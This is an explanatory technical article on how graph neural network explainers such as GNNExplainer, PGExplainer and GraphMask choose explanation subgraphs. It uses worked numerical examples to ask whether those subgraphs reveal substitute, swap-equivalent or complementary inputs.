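# Explanation subgraphs for graph neural networks, and whether they reveal interchangeable inputs

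## What does a graph neural network compute, and when are two of its inputs interchangeable?

A graph consists of nodes, which represent entities, and edges, which represent the relations between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are their contacts. Each node usually carries a list of numbers, its features, such as a code for an atom's chemical element. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with messages from the node's neighbours. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) lists antibacterial discovery, fake news detection and traffic prediction among the applications.

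A trained GNN gives a prediction without a reason, so researchers have built methods that pick out a small part of the graph, called an explanation subgraph, as the reason for one prediction. Such a subgraph may or may not also show that one input could have replaced another, and "replaced" has at least two meanings.

### Message passing and the computation graph

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought at least eight earlier models under one description. In each round, a message function M computes a message for every edge from the representations of its two end nodes and from any features of the edge itself. Each node then sums the messages that arrive, and an update function U combines the sum with the node's current representation. With h_v for the representation of node v, e_vw for the features of the edge between v and w,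 and the sum running over the neighbours w of v:

m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw)

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Training fits M and U to data. Many later GNNs replace the sum with another way of aggregating, such as an average.

For example, three nodes in a row, 1 – 2 – 3, could have one feature each, with values 1, 2 and 4. Each message is a neighbour's current value, and the update adds the sum of the messages to the node's own value.

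| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| After round 2 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 7 + 3 + 6 = 16 | 6 + 7 = 13 |

A real GNN uses vectors instead of single numbers, and its update contains learned weights and a non-linear function, but information travels in the same way. If the feature of node 3 changes from 4 to 5, node 1 still has the value 3 after the first round, because nothing from node 3 has reached it yet. After the second round, node 1 has the value 11 instead of 10.

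Each round is one layer of the network, so the number of layers determines how far away an input can be and still affect a prediction. The nodes and edges whose information can reach a given prediction form its computation graph. For node 1, the computation graph is nodes 1 and 2 and the edge between them in a one-layer GNN, and the whole row in a two-layer GNN. If every node has ten neighbours, two layers bring in up to 100 other nodes and three layers up to 910. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that the computation graph contains all the information the GNN uses for its prediction at a node, so an explainer can ignore everything outside it.

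In node classification, the GNN predicts a label for each node from that node's final representation, for instance which side a member of a karate club will take after the club splits. In graph classification, it predicts one label for the whole graph, for instance whether a molecule will bind to a receptor. To do this, a readout function first combines the final representations of all nodes (in the earlier example, perhaps by adding 10, 16 and 13). The order in which the nodes are numbered should not affect the prediction, so Gilmer and colleagues require a readout that gives the same result under any reordering.

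The explanation of a node's label tends to be one connected piece, because an edge with no path to the node cannot affect its label. When the label is for a whole graph, the parts that matter may lie far apart, as Ying and colleagues point out.

### Post-hoc explanation of one prediction

*Graph Learning* (2025) defines the aim of post-hoc explanation as explaining a trained model's predictions without modifying the model. It distinguishes factual explanations, which keep a part of the graph that preserves the prediction, from counterfactual ones, which look for a minimal part that changes it. According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), most GNN explainers are factual and post-hoc, and explain one instance at a time.

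The usual way to find such an explanation is to change the input and observe the effect on the output. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Perturb-Query" paradigm. The explainer gives every edge a score, uses the scores to weaken the messages along the edges, and runs the unchanged model again. In the three-node example, deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 lowers the two-round value of node 1 from 10 to 6. Halving the messages along that edge instead lowers it to 8. GNNExplainer learns one such scaling number for each edge and can learn another for each feature dimension.

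Edges and node features suit this purpose because a prediction depends on the model's weights, the structure of the computation graph and the features of its nodes, and a post-hoc explainer keeps the weights fixed. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) notes a practical advantage of edges, which is that selecting an edge also selects its two endpoints, so a set of edges already forms a subgraph. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) describes the typical explanation as a small subgraph of the computation graph, a subset of the node features, or both. The textbook chapter *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, by Liu, Feng and Hu, lists whole nodes alongside edges and node features as possible units.

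However, removing one edge can change how strongly another counts. One widely used GNN, the graph convolutional network, divides each message by the square root of the product of the two end nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges). In the row 1 – 2 – 3, the message from node 1 to node 2 has weight 1/√2, about 0.71. Deleting the edge between 2 and 3 and recomputing the degrees raises the weight to 1. Such changes matter for any test that removes inputs to see whether the rest can replace them.

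### Substitutes, swap-equivalent inputs and complements

Let f(x, y) be the model's output for two inputs x and y, each either present (1) or absent (0), with everything else held fixed. The two inputs are *substitutes* for a prediction if f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) both give that prediction and f(0, 0) does not. Without the last condition, any two inputs the model ignores would qualify.

Two inputs are *swap-equivalent* if exchanging their values leaves the output unchanged. For inputs that are either present (1) or absent (0), this means f(1, 0) = f(0, 1), whether or not that output is the prediction being explained. The exchange is informative only when the two values differ, because swapping the values of two edges that are both present leaves the input unchanged.

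Node 2 in the three-node example shows that two features can be swap-equivalent without being substitutes. Suppose the GNN has one layer and labels a node positive if its value is at least 7. Node 2 has a value of exactly 7, the sum of its own feature, 2, and its neighbours' features, 1 and 4. Exchanging the neighbours' features leaves the value at 7, because order doesn't affect a sum. Setting the 1 to zero lowers the value to 6, and setting the 4 to zero lowers it to 3. Either change makes the label negative, so neither feature is enough without the other. The features are swap-equivalent only for this prediction, because the same exchange raises the two-round value of node 1 from 10 to 13.

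For the converse case, suppose the GNN treats messages differently depending on the type of edge, as some models do for chemical bonds. Say it doubles any message sent along the edge between nodes 2 and 3, and the threshold for a positive label is now 3.

- With both neighbours' features in place, node 2 has the value 2 + 1 + 8 = 11.
- With only node 1's feature it has 3, and with only node 3's it has 10, so either one secures the positive label.
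- With neither it has 2, and the label is negative.

The features are therefore substitutes, but they are not swap-equivalent, because exchanging them gives 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 instead of 11.

This exchange changes the score behind the label but not the label. When two inputs are either present or absent and the output is only yes or no, substitutes always pass the swap test as long as everything else stays fixed, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both "yes". If the other inputs can vary, substitutes may fail the swap test even when only labels are compared. Suppose a prediction is positive when (p AND r) OR (q AND s) holds. While r and s are both present, p and q are substitutes. If s is removed, p alone still gives a positive prediction, but q alone does not. A claim that two inputs are interchangeable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it concerns the label or the score, and over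 which inputs it is meant to hold.

*Complements* are inputs that matter only together. Ying and colleagues note that in some graph tasks, an edge is important only when another path closes a cycle with it, and the label depends on both together. The features of node 2's neighbours are also complements when the threshold is 7, so swap-equivalent inputs can be the opposite of substitutes.

A small calculation distinguishes substitutes from complements. Count a positive prediction as 1 and a negative one as 0, and compute

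f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

If either input is enough, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are necessary, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the two contributions add up, it is 0. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) use these four corner values to detect interactions. They say two inputs interact when f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the inputs. In older work on decision criteria, *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls an interaction positive when two criteria are complementary and negative when together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. The calculation does not help identify swap-equivalent inputs, because "either one" and "both" are equally symmetric conditions but get opposite signs.

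### The running example: (a OR b) AND c

Most of these relations appear in one small example. Suppose the input graph contains edges a, b and c, and the prediction is positive when (a OR b) AND c holds. A single round of message passing can compute this if all three edges lead to one node, the messages along a and b are 1 each, the message along c is 2, and the prediction is positive when the messages sum to at least 3.

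| a | b | c | Sum of messages | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | positive |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | negative |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | negative |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |

The first row is the actual input. Edge c has no substitute. As long as c is present, edges a and b are substitutes, because keeping either one keeps the prediction positive and removing both makes it negative. They are also swap-equivalent throughout the table, since rows that differ only by swapping a and b have the same sum.

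How a relates to c depends on b. When b is absent, a and c are complements, because the prediction is positive only if both are present. When b is present, a doesn't affect the label, whether or not c is present. Removing a still lowers the sum from 4 to 3 when b and c are both present, so an explainer that uses the model's score may detect an effect that one using only the label would not.

The rule in the table has a chemical counterpart in MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) repeats the established view that carbon rings with the chemical groups NH2 or NO2 are mutagenic. This matches the rule if a stands for NH2, b for NO2 and c for the ring, though each letter now represents several bonds. The rule describes the chemistry, and a GNN trained on the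 data may have learned something else. The paper also observes that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules and so do not help to tell them apart, which means that learning the "AND c" part would do little to improve a model's predictions.

Papers on GNN explanation seldom describe inputs as interchangeable. They mostly write about redundancy, multiplicity or interaction, and none of these words exactly matches either sense of "interchangeable". *GNNInterpreter* (2022) uses "redundant evidence" for the problem that arises when several explanations are correct but an evaluation compares the explainer's answer with only one of them. More generally, redundant evidence is anything in the input beyond what the prediction needs. This includes edges the model ignores, which aren't substitutes for anything. "Interaction" covers complements as well as substitutes, as the calculation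 above showed.

Looking for multiple explanations comes closest to revealing interchangeable inputs. *Zorro* (2021) searches for several disjoint explanations of one prediction, each sufficient for the model to make the same decision. This search can miss substitutes that depend on a shared input. In the running example, a and b are substitutes because either one is enough when combined with c. But once the search has set aside a and c, only b is left, which is not enough, so the search counts just one explanation.

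## How does GNNExplainer choose edges and node features?

GNNExplainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and searches for a small part of the computation graph on which the GNN still makes that prediction with confidence. Ying and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem over subgraphs, but it is too large to solve directly. They replace it with a problem that gradient descent can handle, then convert the numerical result back into a subgraph. Some of these steps have no guarantee, so the final subgraph may not be the best one by the original objective.

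In a small example, node v has three neighbours, and a one-layer GNN adds up their messages to get a score s. The messages are 3 along edge 1, 0.2 along edge 2 and −1 along edge 3. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into the probability of a positive label. With all three edges, the score is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. Edge 1 is strong evidence for the positive label, edge 2 is weak evidence for it, and edge 3 is evidence against it.

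### The mutual-information objective

The objective uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which reaches 0.69 at p = 0.5. With Y for the label, and G_S for a candidate subgraph together with the features of its nodes, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph that maximises

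I(Y; G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S).

The left-hand side is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the choice of subgraph, because the trained model is fixed. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy, which is the GNN's uncertainty about the label when given only the subgraph.

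| Edges kept | Score | Probability of positive | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Edges 1 and 2 together give the lowest entropy. Without a size limit, minimising entropy tends to keep all the supporting evidence, so Ying and colleagues limit G_S to at most K_M elements. (They describe K_M as a number of nodes in one sentence and as a number of edges in the next.) If K_M allows one edge, the best choice is edge 1.

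"Mutual information" is a loose name for this quantity. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write the first term as the entropy of the prediction on the full computation graph. With that first term, keeping only edge 2 gives 0.32 − 0.69 = −0.37. True mutual information averages over all the values a random subgraph can take and is never negative. GNNExplainer chooses the same subgraph either way.

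Ying and colleagues add that the chosen subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the predicted label. Low entropy alone does not ensure this, because a GNN can also assign high probability to a different label. Suppose v had two edges with message 3 and one with message −4. The full graph has a score of 2 and a positive label. But if the subgraph can keep only one edge, the edge with −4 gives the lowest entropy, and the GNN then assigns 98% probability to the negative label. The version of GNNExplainer used in practice avoids this problem by using a different loss, described below.

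### From whole subgraphs to fractional edges

A graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs, as Luo and colleagues note in a paper on a later explainer. With 100 edges, that is more than 10^30. Ying and colleagues therefore let each edge take any value between 0 and 1 instead of being either included or excluded.

They interpret these fractions as probabilities. The explainer now looks for a distribution over subgraphs, and it minimises the entropy that the GNN has on average across subgraphs drawn from that distribution:

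minimise E[H(Y | G_S)].

Computing this average would still mean running the GNN on a great many subgraphs. The next step swaps the order of the two operations, so that the explainer averages the subgraphs first and then runs the GNN once on the averaged graph:

minimise H(Y | E[G_S]).

Ying and colleagues justify the swap with Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, whose curves bend upwards. The value of such a function at the average is never larger than the average of its values. They call the new objective an upper bound on the old one, but under the convexity assumption it would be a lower bound. This matters because lowering a lower bound does not limit the original quantity, as lowering an upper bound would.

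Ying and colleagues also state that the convexity assumption fails for real neural networks. It already fails in the small graph. If edge 1 is present half of the time and the other two edges never are, the two possible subgraphs have scores of 3 and 0 and entropies of 0.19 and 0.69, which average 0.44. On the averaged graph, edge 1 carries half its message, the score is 1.5, and the entropy is 0.48. A convex function would have given 0.44 or less. The support for the swap is therefore empirical. Ying and colleagues report that minimising the new objective, with some added penalties, often leads to good explanations. The swap also makes the GNN process edges of fractional strength, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

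Ying and colleagues also assume that the edges are independent, so the probability of a subgraph is a product with one factor for each edge. If edges 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the subgraph with only edge 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. The averaged graph is then just the list of edge probabilities, but a distribution with independent edges cannot express a condition like "edge 1 or edge 2, but not both".

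### The loss and its penalties

In practice, GNNExplainer stores one unrestricted number M for each edge and uses m = σ(M) as the edge mask, which scales the messages along that edge. It also replaces the conditional entropy with a cross-entropy loss, which is

−log P(Y = y | masked graph)

for a chosen label y. Minimising this loss raises the probability of y itself, so a subgraph that makes the GNN certain of a different label scores badly. To explain why the model made its prediction, y is the label that the model predicted. Ying and colleagues also allow y to be the true label, in order to ask what would make the model predict it.

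GNNExplainer then adds penalties to the loss. The size penalty is the sum of the mask values multiplied by a weight, which is 0.005 for edges. Another penalty is the entropy of each mask value, −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m). This is the same formula as before, now applied to whether an edge is included. It is highest at m = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it discourages partly included edges. The appendix also lists a weight of 0.5 for a term based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the nodes' degrees and connections. Such terms normally penalise edges between nodes with different values.

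### Two steps of gradient descent

The three-edge graph shows how these parts work together. To make the changes visible within two steps, let both the size penalty and the entropy penalty have a weight of 0.1, and let each step subtract 4 times the gradient. For an edge with message w, and with p for the current probability of the positive label, the gradient of the loss with respect to M is

m(1 − m) × [0.1 − (1 − p)w − 0.1M].

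The first term in the brackets comes from the size penalty and pushes every mask down equally. The second comes from the prediction and raises the mask of an edge whose message supports the label. This effect weakens as p approaches 1. The last term comes from the entropy penalty and pushes each mask toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

All masks start at 0.5, which means M = 0. The score is 0.5 × (3 + 0.2 − 1) = 1.1, and p is 0.75. Since m(1 − m) is 1/4, it cancels the step size of 4, and the new value of M is simply 0.25w − 0.1:

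- For edge 1, it is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65.
- For edge 2, it is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05.
- For edge 3, it is −0.25 − 0.1 = −0.35.

The second step repeats the calculation with the new masks and p = 0.84, which moves the three values to 1.05, −0.12 and −0.64.

| | Mask of edge 1 | Mask of edge 2 | Mask of edge 3 | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| After step 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
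| After step 2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 0.88 |

If the steps continue, the mask of edge 1 approaches 1 and the masks of the other two edges approach 0. The probability then approaches 0.95, which is higher than the 0.90 on the full graph. GNNExplainer removes evidence against the label along with evidence that hardly matters, so the GNN can assign the label a higher probability on the explanation than on the actual input.

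Whether edge 2 stays in the explanation depends on the penalty weight, and nothing in the model determines which weight is right. The edge's message supports the label, but at the start it contributes only 0.05, which is less than the penalty of 0.1, so the first step moved M to −0.05. At the paper's weight of 0.005, that step would have moved M to 0.045, and edge 2 would have stayed in the explanation.

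Ying and colleagues use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 to 300 steps. Adam typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so M would change by at most roughly 0.3 over 300 steps. A mask value that starts at 0.5 would end no higher than about 0.57. If they used exactly these settings, the ranking of the edges must have mattered more than how close the mask values came to 0 or 1.

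The mask's starting values can also affect the explanation. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review of databases and methods, notes that repeated runs can produce different explanations for the same instance. This would be expected when an explainer starts from random masks and minimises a loss with several local minima. The entropy penalty may add to the effect, since it pushes mask values that start just above 0.5 up and those that start just below it down.

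### From mask values to a subgraph

The optimisation gives every edge a number, and a separate step turns these numbers into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues search for the highest threshold that leaves at least K_M elements, and they keep all edges that tie at the threshold. They then keep only the connected piece that contains the node when explaining a node's label, or the largest connected piece when explaining a graph's label. They do this because the correct explanations in their datasets are connected, but the method would discard part of an explanation that consisted of two separate pieces.

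In the example, K_M = 1 selects edge 1, and K_M = 2 adds edge 2, even though edge 2's mask is below 0.5 and falling. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of explanation methods for drug discovery, calls the threshold arbitrary. It also criticises the amount of computation needed to repeat the whole optimisation for every prediction, as do Luo and colleagues. Explaining every molecule in MUTAG would take between about 430,000 and 1.3 million optimisation steps at the GNNExplainer paper's settings. Each run takes little computation, though, because it only involves the computation graph, which had fewer than 100 nodes in the experiments.

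The procedure hardly changes for other tasks. When a GNN predicts a link between two nodes, GNNExplainer learns a mask for each endpoint. When it classifies a whole graph, the mask covers the computation graphs of all nodes together.

### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can learn the feature mask F together with the edge mask. All nodes in the explanation share F, so in MUTAG, where the features encode the chemical element, the mask can show that being a nitrogen atom matters, but not which atoms in the molecule it matters for. The explanation may keep at most K_F features.

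The obvious way to mask a feature is to multiply it by a number between 0 and 1, but this misses features that are important because their value is zero or close to zero. Masking an unimportant feature should have little effect because the GNN's weights for it should be close to zero. But suppose a GNN labels a customer as low-risk because the customer has missed 0 payments. Multiplying 0 by any mask value gives 0, so the prediction doesn't change and the feature looks irrelevant.

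Ying and colleagues solve this by replacing a masked feature with a value Z that they sample from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) × F.

With F = 1, the feature keeps its original value X_S, and with F = 0, it takes the sampled value. If the sample is another customer's 4 missed payments, a mask of 0.25 gives 4 + (0 − 4) × 0.25 = 3. The probability of the low-risk label now falls as the mask falls, which steers gradient descent towards keeping the feature. Because only Z is random, X is a smooth function of F, and the explainer can compute the gradient. It repeats the sampling during the optimisation, so the result does not depend on one replacement value.

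### Prototypes for a whole class

A mask explains one prediction. To describe what a GNN looks for in a whole class, Ying and colleagues combine several explanations into a prototype. They first choose a reference node, usually the one whose representation is closest to the average for the class. They then align every other explanation with the reference node's explanation, which means working out which node in one corresponds to which node in the other. With A_v and X_v for the edges and features of an explanation, and A* and X* for those of the reference, they look for an alignment matrix P that minimises

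|PᵀA_vP − A*| + |PᵀX_v − X*|.

The first term is small when the aligned edges match, and the second when the aligned features match. The entries of P may be fractions, so a node can correspond partly to several others. After alignment, each edge's value in the prototype is its median across all explanations. With ten explanations, the prototype includes an edge that appears in six of them but not one that appears in four.

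Taking the median keeps unusual cases from distorting the prototype, but it can also remove real variation within the class. If six molecules are mutagenic because of an NO2 group and four because of an NH2 group, the prototype may contain only NO2. If a class has three common patterns and none covers half of its members, the prototype may contain none of them. Ying and colleagues assume that members of a class share characteristics, and that assumption fails in these cases.

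Alignment is also difficult. Neighbourhoods vary and contain noise, and using a matrix of fractions often fails to produce a good match between large graphs. The task is closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases quickly as the graphs grow. Ying and colleagues describe a trial with ten explanations from one class and show a MUTAG prototype containing the NO2 group. They do not measure how good the prototypes are, and they call for more research.

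### The 2019 experiments

To check explanations against a known answer, Ying and colleagues created four datasets by planting small patterns, called motifs, in a larger graph and making each node's label depend on its place in a motif. The motif around a node serves as the correct explanation of its label. They also used two real datasets, on which the GNN had to classify whole graphs.

| Dataset | Graphs | Labels |
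|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | A random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached and some random edges added | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside a house |
| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs joined together, with normally distributed node features | Eight combinations of role and community |
| Tree-Cycles | An eight-level binary tree with 80 six-node cycles attached | In a cycle or in the tree |
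| Tree-Grid | The same tree with 3-by-3 grids instead of cycles | In a grid or in the tree |
| MUTAG | 4,337 molecules | Mutagenic or not |
| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 discussion threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges | Question-and-answer or open discussion |

"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a way of growing a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The GNNs were at least 95% accurate on the node datasets and 85% on the graph datasets, so the explainers were applied to well-trained models.

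Because no other GNN explainers were available, the team adapted two existing ideas as baselines. The gradient baseline scores an edge by how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in it. The attention baseline uses a graph attention network, a GNN that learns a weight for each edge as part of its normal computation, and averages these weights over the layers. This baseline is at a disadvantage because its weights are the same no matter which node's label is being explained. It also requires a separate GNN, so the comparison is partly between explanations of different models.

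For the planted datasets, the team treated explanation as the task of classifying whether each edge belongs to the motif. A good explainer gives motif edges higher scores than other edges. By this measure, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset.

Ying and colleagues set K_M to the size of the true motif on the planted datasets, so the extracted subgraphs were already the right size. Someone explaining a real prediction doesn't know the right size in advance. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the planted motif, but a trained GNN may reach the correct label without using all of it.

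On the real datasets, the team set K_M to 10 and compared the explanations with prior knowledge but did not score them. In the MUTAG example, GNNExplainer selected the carbon ring and the NH2 and NO2 groups, while both baselines missed the ring. On Reddit-Binary, it selected two or three highly connected users in question-and-answer threads, which fits a few experts answering many questions. The explanations of open discussions looked more like trees, with many replies branching from one topic.

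With explanations limited to five features, the feature mask selected carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen for a molecule in MUTAG, and the relevant feature in BA-Community. The gradient baseline gave high scores to irrelevant features. These results come from individual examples in figures, so they show that GNNExplainer can find sensible structures and features but not how often it does.

### How the PyTorch Geometric version differs

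Many GNNExplainer users run the version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs. Its 2.5.0 code (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*) keeps the main idea of learning masks by gradient descent but differs from the 2019 paper in several ways.

| | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Masked features | Move towards a value sampled from the data | Move towards zero |
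| Feature mask | One for all nodes | One for all nodes, one value per node, or a separate value for every feature of every node |
| Weights on edge masks | Size 0.005, Laplacian 0.5, and an entropy term | Size 0.005, entropy 1.0, no Laplacian term |
| Adam settings | Learning rate 0.001, 100 to 300 steps | Learning rate 0.01, 100 steps by default |
| Result | A connected subgraph | Mask values, with an optional threshold |

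The change to masked features brings back the problem of the customer with no missed payments. Multiplying a zero by the mask still gives zero, so the library's version cannot show that a feature with a value of zero is important. Users can work around this by encoding the feature differently, for instance with one input for "has missed payments" and another for "has missed none".

Giving every feature of every node its own mask value makes the explanation more specific, because the result can show that a feature matters at one node but not at another. PyTorch Geometric's tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* does this in its example. A graph with 100 nodes and 50 features then has 5,000 feature mask values to learn, instead of the 50 it would have if all nodes shared one mask.

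The library also adds a step that the paper does not describe. After the first round of optimisation, the code checks which edges and features had a nonzero gradient. It treats only these as part of the prediction, applies the penalties only to them, and gives all others a final score of zero. In a large graph, this removes everything outside the computation graph. It can also remove an edge inside the computation graph if its message is zero.

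According to PyTorch Geometric's documentation for a later version, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer*, users should consider adjusting the size penalty when the nodes in their data have more neighbours than those in the original experiments. The page describes the penalty as proportional to the number of nodes in the explanation, but the code multiplies the penalty's weight by the sum of the edge masks. Unlike the 2.5.0 code, the later version also accepts heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of nodes or edges.

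With the default settings, M can change by a total of about 1 over 100 steps, so a mask that starts near 0.5 will usually end between about 0.27 and 0.73. The user therefore has to choose a cutoff. The two main options in PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain* are to keep all edges that score above a fixed value or to keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. Without either, the library's subgraph-extraction function removes only edges with a score of exactly zero. Since a sigmoid never reaches zero, the explanation then contains every edge that had a non-zero gradient in the first step.

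## How do later methods choose an explanation subgraph?

GNNExplainer solves a new optimisation problem for every prediction, learns a separate mask value for each edge, and rewards a subgraph only for preserving the prediction when the rest of the graph is removed. Later methods change each of these choices.

### One network for many graphs

Luo and colleagues' PGExplainer computes its masks with a small neural network. For each edge, the network takes the trained GNN's representations of the two end nodes and returns one number, ω. If the prediction concerns a node v, the network also takes v's representation, because an edge can matter for one node's label and not for another's.

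During training, PGExplainer turns ω into a random edge weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ((ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ω) / τ).

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ, the temperature, determines how close the weights come to 0 or 1. Suppose ω = 1. With τ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.32, and ε = 0.5 gives 0.88. With τ = 0.1, the same values of ε give 0.02 and almost exactly 1. As τ approaches zero, the edge becomes either fully present, with probability e^ω/(1 + e^ω) ≈ 0.73, or absent. Because all the randomness comes from ε, the weight is a smooth function of ω, so gradient descent can train the network.

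The loss compares the GNN's prediction on the sampled graph with its prediction on the full graph, summed over many graphs. GNNExplainer's size and entropy penalties remain. After training, PGExplainer needs only one pass over the edges of a new graph, and the user keeps the edges with the highest values of ω. Luo and colleagues found that this was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting the time to train the network. On datasets with known motifs, PGExplainer also ranked motif edges above other edges more reliably than GNNExplainer, with relative gains of up to 13.0% when explaining node labels and 24.7% when explaining graph labels.

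PGExplainer has no feature mask, and it still treats edges as independent, so the highest-scoring edges can lie in separate parts of the graph. Luo and colleagues propose a penalty that gives adjacent edges similar weights, which tends to keep the explanation connected, but they left it out of their main experiments to keep the comparison fair.

GraphMask also trains one network, but makes a separate decision about every edge in every layer. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, designed it for GNNs that process language, where an edge may carry useful information in the first layer and none in the second. The network takes the current representations of the two end nodes and the message between them, and returns a gate z:

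new message = z × message + (1 − z) × b.

The vector b is a learned baseline, one for each layer, that replaces each dropped message, so the number of messages stays the same. Deleting messages instead can produce a misleading explanation, because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of those neighbours disappear. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the model's output within a set tolerance of the original. The gates can reach exactly zero, unlike the output of a sigmoid.

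Schlichtkrull and colleagues also identify a problem they call hindsight bias, which arises when a mask is optimised for one prediction at a time. The optimiser has access to the final prediction, so it can discard edges that the model used if a smaller set gives the same prediction. GraphMask's network receives only the information available to the GNN at each layer, and it has to work across many graphs.

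To test this, they trained a GNN on small star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges to decide whether one given colour was more common than another. It can do this only by counting all edges of both colours, so those edges make up the correct explanation. In the table, precision is the percentage of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the percentage of correct edges that the method selected.

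| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest set of edges to erase | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| GraphMask, optimised for each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 |

If red edges outnumber blue ones, a single red edge is enough to preserve the prediction. Otherwise, the prediction stays the same even with every edge removed. The per-graph methods correctly found these minimal sufficient solutions, but they omitted the other red edges, any of which could have replaced the one they kept. GraphMask's explanation includes all the red edges but doesn't mark them as substitutes.

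The problem also appeared in a three-layer question-answering GNN. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of its total score to the first layer, although dropping that layer reduced accuracy by 26%, while dropping the last layer reduced it by 7%.

### When a mask follows the sign of a gradient

Learning a mask may add little to computing edge gradients, which is much simpler. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes as the edge's weight changes, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients of all edges. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) works out when GNNExplainer's masks amount to the signs of these gradients.

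When a one-layer linear GNN chooses between two labels and the subgraph can be any size, the subgraph with the highest mutual information consists of exactly the edges that raise the predicted label's score. In the earlier graph with messages 3, 0.2 and −1, these are edges 1 and 2, the pair with the lowest entropy.

For deeper GNNs, He and Mishne prove that, taking one edge at a time, the best mask value is 1 if the gradient stays positive for every edge weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if it stays negative. The size of the gradient makes no difference, so strong and weak evidence for a label get the same mask value unless the penalties separate them.

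Their analysis also covers explanations that treat each layer separately, as GraphMask does. In a linear GNN, the gradient of an edge in one layer equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer. The row 1 – 2 – 3 with features 1, 2 and 4 shows why the layers have to be separate. If the edge between nodes 1 and 2 has weight w₁ in the first round and w₂ in the second, the final value of node 1 is

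1 + 2w₁ + w₂(6 + w₁).

With both weights at 1, the value is 10, as before. The gradient for w₁ is 3, and removing the edge from the first round lowers the value by 3. For w₂, the gradient and the decrease are both 7. But if one weight w covers both rounds, the value is 1 + 8w + w². At w = 1, the gradient is then 10, while removing the edge lowers the value by 9.

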